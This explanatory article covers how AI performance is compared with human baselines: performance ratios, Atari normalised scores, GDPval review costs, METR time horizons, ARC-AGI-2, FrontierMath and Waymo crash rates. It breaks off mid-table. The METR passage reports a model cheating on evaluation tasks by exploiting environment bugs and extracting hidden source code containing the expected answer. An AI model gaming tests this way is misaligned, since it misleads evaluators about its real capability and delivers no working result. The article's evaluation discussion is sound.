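# Ratio-based comparisons of AI and human performance

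## What a performance ratio is and where it came from

A performance ratio divides an AI system's performance on a task by human performance on the same task. If a system completes 30 acceptable items in an hour and a person completes 20, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means equal performance, which people commonly read as "human level", and a ratio above 1 means the system did better.

This small example has every part of a larger comparison. The items are the output, and someone has to decide which ones are acceptable. The hour is the resource, which could also be money or the number of actions taken. Output per unit of resource is the output rate. The person's 20 is the human baseline, and it depends on who did the work, under what conditions, and which statistic of their results (such as the mean or the best) went into the comparison. Dividing one rate in items per hour by the other cancels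 the units and leaves a plain number. People can therefore set ratios from different tasks side by side, though the ratios may not mean the same thing.

Changing any of these parts can change the ratio, even if the system stays the same. If a checker rejects ten of the machine's 30 items, the ratio falls to 1. If the person in the comparison is a practised worker who completes 40 items, it falls to 0.75. If the system costs $2 an hour and the person costs $30, comparing output per dollar instead of per hour gives 15 items for the system and two thirds of an item for the person, a ratio of 22.5.

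For many measures, such as time, cost and errors, a lower figure is better. Dividing the AI figure by the human figure would give better systems smaller ratios, so people usually divide the human figure by the AI figure instead. In the example, the system needs 2 minutes for an item and the person needs 3, so the time ratio is 3 divided by 2, which is again 1.5. If a person makes 6 errors in 100 records and a system makes 2, the error ratio is 3, but a system that makes no errors has no ratio because the calculation would require dividing by zero.

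### Differences, percentiles and win rates

Subtraction is a simpler way than division to compare a machine with a person. If a system completes 30 items an hour and a person completes 20, the difference is 10 items an hour and the ratio is 1.5. If they complete 3 and 2, the ratio is still 1.5, but the difference is only one item an hour. A difference keeps its units, which suits a manager with a backlog to clear.

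A percentile places the system in a ranking of people. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks), uses percentiles for most of its grades. A "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" one at or above the 90th. The comparison group includes only adults with the relevant skill, which for English writing means those who are literate and fluent in English. Unlike a ratio to the average, a percentile depends on how widely people differ. Suppose the baseline of 20 is the average of ten people. If two of them complete more than the system's 30 items, the system outperforms eight of the ten. If all ten complete between 18 and 22, it outperforms everyone. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases. Once a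 system has outperformed the whole sample, further improvement cannot change its rank.

The last common form is the head-to-head win rate, the share of direct contests that the system wins. It needs only a way to pick the winner, not a countable output or a fixed standard, so it works for essays as well as chess. The forum post *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* traces the method to the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who showed in 1927 how repeated pairwise comparisons can recover an underlying scale. The method's best-known descendant is the Elo system, which estimates chess players' strength from the results of their games.

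A win rate doesn't show the margin of victory. Against an opponent that steadily completes 20 items an hour, a system that completes 21 every hour wins every contest, and so does one that completes 200. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a paper on testing programs with video games, gives a real example. A program called BASS scored significantly better than one called Basic on 32 games and significantly worse on 18, but the paper concludes from the full spread of scores that BASS performed only slightly better. According to the paper, such paired tests tend to magnify differences that are small but statistically significant.

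### The Turing Ratio and task breadth

The performance ratio as a general measure of machine intelligence goes back at least to 2002 and grew out of criticism of the Turing test. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by typed text and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine, and the machine either passes or fails. Masum, Christensen and Oppacher proposed a graded measure instead in *The Turing Ratio* (2002), a paper for a conference on evolutionary computation. The journal article *The Turing Ratio* (2003) explains that the Turing test is of limited use for anything whose performance differs substantially from a person's.

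A program with a hundredth of a person's ability and a program with half of it both fail the test, so it cannot measure the progress from one to the other. A machine that is far better than people at something has to hide this to pass. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a survey of such tests, point out that a contestant does well to fake typing errors and pretend that it cannot do hard sums quickly. They also describe a case in which a judge mistook a human contestant for a machine because the judge thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

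Like Masum and his co-authors, Matthew Mahoney wanted a graded measure. Legg and Hutter describe his proposal to replace the pass-or-fail verdict with a text-compression test. He reasoned that anyone who can predict text well can also store it in less space. The best programs of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, helped by their general knowledge, needed about 1. Because fewer bits are better, the human figure is the numerator, and the ratio is about 0.67.

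Despite its name, the Turing Ratio relied heavily on head-to-head comparison. The 2003 article takes its examples from games and from "talent levels" derived from pairwise contests, and Legg and Hutter liken the scheme to the international chess ratings. It is not obvious that one chess rating can be divided by another, so moving from ratings to a ratio needs separate justification. The article also describes a related idea, "intelligence amplification", which compares the benefit of a computation with everything invested in it, including programmer time and hardware. This is a much broader definition of the resource than the hour of running time in the opening example.

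A ratio on one task is limited evidence of intelligence, so the 2003 article considers task breadth, weighting each ratio by how frequent and important its task is. Doing well at a broad range of tasks then serves as an empirical definition of intelligence. To illustrate this with invented numbers and a plain weighted average, suppose a system has a ratio of 0.6 on a task that comes up 100 times a week and a ratio of 3 on a task that comes up 10 times a week.

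| Weights | Routine task (ratio 0.6) | Rare task (ratio 3) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Frequency only | 100 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Frequency times importance, with the rare task five times as important | 100 | 50 | 1.4 |

The same two measurements put the system below human level or well above it, because each row reflects a different judgement of what matters. Frequency can be counted, but importance is harder to measure. Legg and Hutter consider it a central problem in building any intelligence test to decide which tasks belong in the set and how broad, important and relevant each one is. They add that Masum and his colleagues acknowledged this as an open challenge. The survey graded each test on twelve properties, such as whether it is formal, unbiased or practical, and marked the Turing Ratio "unknown" on seven of them. In that table, "unknown" usually means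 that a test is not specified closely enough to judge.

### Atari and the human-normalised score

The ratio became routine through video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* introduced software that lets a program play hundreds of games written for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The purpose was to test general ability by having one program play many games. But each game awards points in its own way, so researchers can't meaningfully add up or average the raw scores.

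*The Arcade Learning Environment* proposed rescaling each score against a range, by subtracting the bottom of the range and dividing by its width, and tried several ranges. One option was to divide by the score of a program pressing buttons at random. On *Freeway* random play scores close to zero, so respectable scores of 10 to 20 turned into thousands, while on *Asteroids* no learning program got above 1 after rescaling. Another option was to run the range from the worst of the competing programs to the best. That kept every score between 0 and 1 but compared the programs only with each other. On *Venture* the best program received 1.0, although no program came close to a human score. The paper called human scores a natural thing to include, but cautioned that people often play without trying to maximise their score and bring knowledge from outside the game.

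In 2015 the company DeepMind announced DQN, a program that learned to play games from the screen image and the score. The announcement, *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), set random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%. DQN did better than earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games, and on more than half of the games it performed at more than 75% of the tester's level. The accompanying article in *Nature* had "human-level control" in its title, so "human level" was already a somewhat loose term when the measure was introduced.

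The calculation behind those percentages is the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (AI score − random score) / (human score − random score)

If the AI system scores 600, random play 100 and the human 1,100, the result is 500 divided by 1,000, or 0.5. The system's score is halfway between the random-play score and the human score.

Atari scores show why the random-play score is subtracted. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists DeepMind's random and human reference scores for 26 games and, eleven years on, still normalises with them. On *Krull*, random play averages 1,598 points and the professional 2,665.5. A program that presses buttons at random would therefore reach 60% of human performance on a plain ratio, but its human-normalised score is 0, as it should be. A plain ratio works even less well on *Pong*, where the score is the player's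 points minus the opponent's and can fall below zero. Random play averages −20.7 there and the human 14.6. A program that draws level with its opponent scores 0, so its plain ratio is also 0, but its human-normalised score is 0.59 because it has come more than half of the way from random play to the human score.

Using a human score as the reference is a convention, and the arithmetic works with other references too. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) gives the human version of the formula and then a second version that uses the score of an older program, Double DQN, instead. It also reports the improvement on each game as the difference between two human-normalised scores, so ratios and differences can appear in a single chart. Researchers have argued over how DeepMind's testers got their scores.

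### What a ratio of 1, or of 10, is taken to mean

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) states the standard interpretation of the scale, in which 1.0 indicates human-level performance and higher values suggest superhuman ability. Researchers agree less on how much weight to give differences above 1. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes a capped version of the score that counts every value above 1 as exactly 1 and every negative value as 0, so a program that scores ten times the human mark is rated the same as one that just reaches it.

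The reference scores give some support to that caution. On *Breakout* the gap between random play and the professional is only 28.8 points, so a program reaches a human-normalised score of 10 at about 290 points. On *Pong* a match ends when one side has 21 points, so the highest possible normalised score is 1.18, for a program that wins every match 21 to nil. Much of the difference between the two ratios comes from how the games keep score, so a reader who saw only the ratios might wrongly conclude that the *Breakout* program was more remarkable.

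Some researchers object to comparing AI performance with human performance. Chollet (2019) observed that the field still gravitates towards comparing the skill of AI systems and people at particular tasks, such as board games and video games, and argued that skill alone is not a sufficient measure of intelligence. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, reports an article in *Science* calling for evaluators to stop asking whether an AI system can imitate, match or replace a human. But people deciding whether to hand a task to an AI system need to know how it compares with whoever does the task now, and a ratio expresses that comparison compactly.

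An ordinary performance ratio doesn't measure robustness, which is how well performance holds up when inputs, tasks or conditions change. Measuring robustness takes at least two measurements, one before the change and one after it, whereas an ordinary ratio comes from a single set of conditions. People therefore read too much into a high ratio when they take it as a sign of robustness. Even researchers who do change the conditions may not retest people under them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tested programs on altered Atari games but used human scores from the original games, and acknowledged that testing people on the altered games would have been the correct method.

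## What counts as the AI system's output

An AI system may write a report in a minute, but that minute is only part of the work if somebody must then find and fix errors. Counting the reports a client would accept is usually more useful than counting drafts, which measures only drafting speed, but the calculation should then include the time people spend checking, repairing and redoing the work.

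### The effective time ratio

Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to write a report and an AI system needs 1 minute. The time ratio is 60. The firm won't send out a report that nobody has read, so an employee spends 15 minutes reviewing each one, which brings the total to 16 minutes and the ratio down to 3.75. The reviewer rejects 40% of the reports, and someone then writes those by hand at 60 minutes each. Spread over all the reports, the rewriting adds 24 minutes. The expected time for an acceptable report is therefore

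1 + 15 + 0.4 × 60 = 40 minutes

and the ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. This is the effective time ratio, the time a person needs for a task divided by the expected time to get an acceptable result with the AI system's help. In general,

effective time ratio = H / (M + R + f × H)

where H is the time a person needs, M the machine's time, R the review time and f the share of outputs that the reviewer rejects.

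People account for 39 of the 40 minutes, so even if the system wrote its reports instantly, the ratio would rise only from 1.5 to 1.54. If the system kept its speed but the reviewer rejected 20% of its reports instead of 40%, the expected time would fall to 28 minutes and the ratio would rise to 2.1. Every report takes 16 minutes to draft and review, and every accepted one saves 60 minutes of writing, so the reviewer has to accept more than 27% of them for the firm to save time. If the reviewer rejected 80%, the expected time would be 64 minutes and the ratio would be 0.94.

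The result also depends on what happens after a rejection. If an employee can repair a bad report in 20 minutes instead of starting again, the expected time is 24 minutes and the ratio 2.5. If the system writes a second draft before anyone writes by hand, and that draft also has a 60% chance of passing, the expected time is 32 minutes and the ratio 1.9. The second draft's chance of passing may be lower, however. If the system fails on the same reports every time, the second draft only adds 16 minutes to each of them, and the ratio drops to 1.3.

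The formula assumes that nobody checks the person's work, so it understates the system's advantage when someone does. If every human-written report also gets a 15-minute review, the times are 75 minutes without the system and 46 with it, a ratio of 1.6.

### GDPval with and without review

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) made this calculation for office work. OpenAI built the GDPval test from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, and the speed and cost analysis covers 220 of those tasks. Professionals supplied the tasks along with their own finished work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with the professional's, without labels showing which was which.

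A professional took 404 minutes on average to complete a task, which cost $361 in wages. An expert took 109 minutes, or $86, to assess a model's work. OpenAI's GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional, or about 4.5 minutes a task, and its work beat the professional's in 39% of comparisons. The researchers assumed that an expert would review each result and redo the task by hand whenever the model had not won. The average time per task is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as the professional working alone. They also considered an expert who keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough.

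| Model | Share of comparisons won | Speed: model alone | Speed: one try, then redo | Speed: repeated tries | Cost: model alone | Cost: one try, then redo | Cost: repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

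The raw and effective ratios rank the four models in opposite orders. GPT-4o was the fastest and cheapest but had the worst effective ratio, since an expert who relied on it would have needed about 15% longer than one who ignored it. GPT-5 was the slowest and saved the most time.

Some of the study's assumptions make the models look worse than they would in practice. It assumes that each retry has the same chance of success and takes as long to review as the first, although an expert would correct the prompt and get quicker at checking. It also leaves out any review of the professional's own work. Other choices make the models look better, such as leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes and using prompts that spelled out everything the task required. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the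 missing context.

Later models have won more often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the model won or tied 70.9% of comparisons, at more than 11 times the speed of professionals and less than 1% of the cost. The speed and cost figures exclude human oversight. If review still takes 109 minutes and the expert accepts ties as well as wins, the formula above gives an effective time ratio of at least 1.5. GPT-5.2's raw speed ratio is far below GPT-5's 90, but it probably saves more time. By 2026 the best model won or tied about 74% of comparisons, according to a conference poster by the *GDPval* team.

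### The quality bar

In GDPval's calculation, a result passes only if an expert prefers it to the work of an experienced professional. A firm might accept weaker work. Patwardhan and colleagues had further experts grade the GPT-5 results that had lost. About 29% of these ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert preferred the model's version. That leaves roughly half in which the model's version was acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

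If a firm redid only the bad and catastrophic results, it would reject about 18% of GPT-5's work instead of 61%. With the same drafting and review times, lowering the standard from "better than the expert" to "fit for use" would raise the effective time ratio from 1.12 to about 2.2, with no change in the model. This estimate is rough because experts often disagree about the same piece of work.

When a program checks the answers, the quality bar is a rule for what counts as success. The best-known example is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model runs.

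In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

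Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure fits the purpose of the task, because a customer who wanted working software gets nothing from a program that has only found the answer key. But the attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the work honestly, so this rule, which gives the lowest figure, may understate the model's ability. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It added that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the number of disputed attempts depends partly on the tester.

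The ratio of 270 hours to 11.3 hours also doesn't mean 24 times the ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks took humans with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that took humans about 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that took about 2 minutes. Increasing a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

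The scoring rule also treats human and AI failures differently. METR bases a task's length on the people who completed it and ignores those who failed. The forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the estimates with the failed human attempts included, which raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. The growth trend is more robust than any single horizon, since the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

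A program can apply a success rule only to work that it can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, also covers work that a program can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports some of the results. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. If a model produced a hundred test designs in an hour, simple counting would give it a very high output rate, but its rate of acceptable work would be zero if none were useful.

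Everyday work may also demand more of AI than test tasks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies. Naam is a commentator with a case to make, and the two sets of figures do not measure quite the same thing because the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Still, he plausibly attributes the gap to test designers' need for clear success criteria, which leads them to choose tidier problems than most people face at work.

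### Time budgets and parallel copies

Anyone comparing AI and human performance also has to set how long each side may work, or how much it may spend. In November 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps by themselves) with human experts on machine-learning research problems. The agents did better on short time budgets and the experts did better on long ones. The same agents and experts could therefore produce a ratio above or below 1, depending on the time limit. Those agents are now long out of date, but the pattern has reappeared since.

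METR has since made the crossing point a measure, called the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it. METR tested the measure on a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people put in about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised entry.

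The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%, so an agent that used its whole budget for a gain of 1.5% would have a ratio of less than 0.4. The same agent might do better than humans on a budget of $1,000. METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain, though it does include the time contestants spent on ideas that didn't work, which was most of their hours.

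Parallel copies complicate the budget further. Suppose the firm runs 60 copies of the system, each on a different report. They write 60 reports in a minute, while one person writes one in an hour, so the raw ratio is 3,600. But employees still spend an average of 39 minutes on review and rewriting for each acceptable report, so one employee can finish only about 1.5 reports an hour, however many copies are running. More reviewers could finish more reports, but the fair comparison would then be with the same number of people writing by hand.

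A firm can also set several copies to work on the same report and keep the best result. If each draft independently has a 60% chance of being acceptable, the chance that at least one of four is acceptable is 97%. A reviewer still has to find it, and reading all four takes 60 minutes, as long as writing the report from scratch. The method saves time only if checking is quick. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 produce four versions of each piece of work and used GPT-5 again to pick the best, which removes most of the human checking but relies on the model's own judgement. They also changed the prompt, and attribute a rise of 5 percentage points in the win rate to the prompting. GDPval had only one human version of each piece of work, so a win rate obtained this way compares the best of four AI attempts with a single human attempt.

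### Activity and finished products

Even acceptable work may be only one stage in making something that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of software development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They studied people using AI tools, so their figures do not compare an AI system working alone with a person. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

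There were three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task by themselves until it is ready for review. The table shows the estimated output of developers who adopted all three, as a multiple of output without the tools.

| Stage | What it counts | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Raw text of programs | 17.3 |
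| Files touched | Files that the developer changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | Saved bundles of related changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | Changes submitted for others to review | 2.5 |
| Projects | Separate collections of code worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | Packaged versions of the software | 1.3 |

The gain is more than 1,600% when output is counted in lines of code, 180% in commits and 30% in releases. Lines of code are a poor measure because a tool can use more lines to do the same job, but the gain still shrinks between commits and releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had grown but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

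They attribute this to a bottleneck at the later stages, where people still have to review the changes and prepare a release. They express this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-generated work and the human effort that follows it. That is close to zero, the value at which every piece of code would need a fixed amount of human work to become a product. If the elasticity were high, extra code could replace that work. The study excludes companies' internal software and measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, so it may miss some of the benefit.

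A similar gap appears in METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Over the year from October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The first figure comes from informal polls and interviews about a recent model, while the second covers a whole year and depends on more than staff productivity, so delays at later stages of the work don't explain all of the difference. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further progress.

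### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the arithmetic of such bottlenecks. It comes from parallel computing, where some parts of a calculation can run on many processors at once and others cannot. *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware*, an article on usability research, applies it to people working with computers. If the computer's part of a job takes time Tc, the person's part takes Tp, and the computer becomes F times as fast, then

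speed-up of the whole job = (Tc + Tp) / (Tc / F + Tp)

If a computer and a person each spend 30 minutes on a 60-minute job, making the computer 100 times as fast cuts its half to 0.3 minutes and the whole job to 30.3 minutes. The whole job is then 1.98 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast computer could only double its speed. If the computer's part took 54 of the 60 minutes, the same 100-fold speed-up would make the whole job 9.2 times as fast, with a limit of 10. According to the article, letting the two work at the same time helps less as the computer gets faster, because less of its work is left to overlap with the person's.

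The law treats the human part as fixed, but it can change. In the report example, the effective time ratio could not rise above 1.54 as long as people spent an average of 39 minutes on each report. If a better system writes clearer reports, so that review takes 5 minutes instead of 15 and the reviewer rejects only 10% of them, the expected time is 1 + 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 12 minutes. The ratio then rises to 5, although the machine is no faster.

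## Which humans set the baseline, and under what conditions

Researchers who set a human baseline have to choose the people, the conditions and the statistic. The people may be members of the public, professionals or record holders. The conditions include practice, pay, tools, instructions and time. In RE-Bench, changing only the time limit changed whether the agents or the experts did better. The statistic may be the mean, the median, the best individual result or a pooled result, which counts a task as solved if anyone in the group solved it.

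Whether an AI system's ratio to humans is above or below 1 can depend on the statistic used to summarize the human scores. Suppose ten people each try the same 20 puzzles and solve 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 10, 14, 16 and 18 of them, and at least one person solves each puzzle. An AI system that solves 9 has a ratio of 0.9 against the mean of 10, about 1.13 against the median of 8, and 0.45 against the group's combined score of 20.

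| Statistic | Human baseline | Ratio for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 8 | 1.13 |
| Mean | 10 | 0.90 |
| Second-best person | 16 | 0.56 |
| Best person | 18 | 0.50 |
| Pooled group | 20 | 0.45 |

The system did better than six of the ten people but worse than their average, because three strong solvers pull the mean above the median. Test designers sometimes revise their choice of baseline. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level of that test moved from the second-best player to the median player. In the ten-person example, the same change would double the ratio.

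A pooled baseline also depends on the size of the group. If each person has an independent 20% chance of solving each puzzle, five people between them solve about 67% of the puzzles and ten people about 89%, even though the people in both groups are equally skilled.

### Atari: a games tester or the world record

The usual human baseline for Atari games comes from DeepMind's professional games tester. A tester's job is to play many games rather than master one, so "professional" does not imply a high standard of play. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call it a "beginner" baseline and argue that it does not support claims of superhuman play.

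"Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?" calculates human-normalised scores for the world records in 58 of 61 games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The median record scored about 4,400% and the mean was about 99,300%. Rainbow, the leading program at the time, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%. On a typical game, Rainbow's lead over random play was about twice the tester's, and the record holder's was about 44 times the tester's.

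Toromanoff and his co-authors then replaced the tester's score in the formula with the world record. Rainbow and its game scores were unchanged, but its median fell from about 200% to 4.2%, and it beat the record on only two games.

Changing the conditions had a smaller effect. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, such as having the game sometimes repeat the program's last action so that the program couldn't simply memorise a winning sequence. The median fell to 2.6%, a loss nearly as large as the gap between Rainbow and the older DQN. They also removed the time limit. Researchers had usually stopped each game after 5 or 30 minutes, whereas record holders had played for hours. On easy games such as *Atlantis*, where a good program never loses its last life, the score grows with the time allowed, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute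 one. Without a limit, Rainbow beat three records instead of one, but its median rose only to 2.8%, so the time limit explains little of the gap between Rainbow and the human records on a typical game.

The record baseline is also biased, because it compares a person's best game, out of however many they played, with a program's average over 100 consecutive games. Using each program's best game would be fairer and would raise the programs' scores, though probably not enough to close a gap this wide on most games.

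The tester's score and the human world record are both legitimate baselines, but they support different claims. A program that beats the tester plays better than someone who knows games but hasn't specialised in this one. It must beat the world record to be called superhuman, in the sense of better than any person. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* makes the same argument and adds further measures based on world records.

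### ARC-AGI-2: two human scores for one test

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, which also made ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The results table that ARC Prize (2025) published at launch listed two human scores, 100% for the "human panel (at least 2 humans)" and 60% for the "human panel (average)".

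The higher figure, the panel's score, was bound to be 100% because ARC Prize admitted a puzzle to the scored sets only if at least two people had solved it within two tries. That score shows that some people can solve each puzzle, not that any one person can solve them all.

In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 participants from a range of occupations over three rounds. Participants worked alone at computers in a conference room after a short tutorial. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The results yield several different averages.

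| Human figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved, at least in part |
| 75% | Successful attempts, averaged puzzle by puzzle after selection |
| 66% | Successful attempts at individual test grids after selection |
| 62% | Successful attempts at individual test grids, including many from puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped |
| 60% | The "average" in ARC Prize's launch table |

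The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives a lower estimate, but only for the "semi-private" set, the 120 unpublished puzzles used to score AIs on the public leaderboard. Nine or ten people tried each puzzle and about 4.8 solved it on average, so the average success rate was at most 53%. The post plausibly attributes the 75% figure to a large set of easier training puzzles.

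The same post gives a score of 52.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is a ratio of 0.53 against the panel and 0.88 against the average of 60%. The panel's score is 100%, so no system can get a ratio above 1 against it. If 9.5 people tried each puzzle, the forum estimate becomes about 51% and GPT-5.2's ratio against it about 1.05. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, for ratios of 0.85 against the panel, 1.42 against the average and about 1.7 against the forum estimate.

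The testing conditions probably lowered the human average. Participants had a fixed time rather than a fixed number of puzzles, so, as the forum post points out, they could earn the most by skipping hard ones. Chollet and his co-authors counted any puzzle viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so even a quick skip could count as a failure. Some puzzles may also have more than one reasonable answer, in which case a wrong answer is partly bad luck.

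The two-person rule is also a weaker guarantee than it seems. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, a group of nine testers will still include two or more solvers about 26% of the time, so a puzzle that hard can enter the test by chance.

According to the forum post, the 98% that ARC Prize's table lists for the panel on the older ARC-AGI-1 comes from one person who tried all 100 private puzzles. The table therefore doesn't show that the newer test is slightly easier for people, and Chollet and his co-authors designed that test to need more thought. The average of 64% for ARC-AGI-1 comes from a different group, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to *H-ARC* (2024), the study that tested them, different pay, more time pressure or a broader sample might have changed the average.

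Pay affects the cost ratio more directly. ARC Prize put the human cost at $17 a puzzle, including the fee for turning up, but believes people could do the work for $2 to $5. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 a puzzle. The human-to-AI cost ratio is therefore about 9 using the actual payments, and between 1.1 and 2.6 using ARC Prize's lower estimate.

### FrontierMath: one team or eight

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In 2025 Epoch held a contest at MIT to find a human baseline for it, and reported the results in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* About forty people competed in eight teams. They were either specialists, such as people with doctorates, or undergraduates with strong competition records. The teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write programs, but not use generative AI.

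OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best AI system on the test, solved 5 of the 23 problems, or 22%. The average team solved 19%, so the ratio of AI to human performance was about 1.15. The strongest teams solved about 26%, which gives a ratio of 0.83. The eight teams pooled solved 35%, which gives 0.63.

The pooled figure gives people eight tries at each problem and the model only one. The average team is a low baseline because none of the eight teams had specialists in all four of the advanced fields the problems covered. Epoch AI concluded the right human baseline was probably between 20% and 30%, which puts the model's ratio between 0.7 and 1.1. Chance also matters because there were so few problems, and the model led the average team by less than one problem.

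Epoch chose problems that suited the participants' backgrounds, because it wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge. This favoured the human teams, but the time limit probably put them at a disadvantage. Four and a half hours for 23 problems is about 12 minutes of team time each, while participants who answered a survey had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The model took 5 to 20 minutes a problem. The contest's scoring may also have lowered the human baseline slightly. The baseline counts every problem equally, but advanced problems earned two points and easier ones earned one, so a team playing to win wouldn't necessarily try to solve as many problems as possible.

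Epoch then reweighted the results to estimate how people would do on the full test, which has a smaller share of the hardest problems. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled teams' score to 52%. It also raised o4-mini's score to 37%, although the model's measured score on the full test was only 19%. The ratio of the model's score to the average team's is 1.2 if both are adjusted, but 0.63 if the adjusted human score is compared with the model's measured score. Epoch doubted that the adjustment was sound because the contest's easier problems may have been unusually easy for their level.

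### Driverless cars

Researchers assemble the human baseline for driving from police reports and traffic counts rather than from a test. Most of the work is making those records comparable with a company's records of its own cars. The usual measure is crashes per million miles. Traffic researchers divide the driverless car's crash rate by the human one, so a rate ratio below 1 means the driverless car crashes less often, and a rate ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a performance ratio of 4.

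Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service covered by these studies, published the newest large comparison. Its *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 |
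| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

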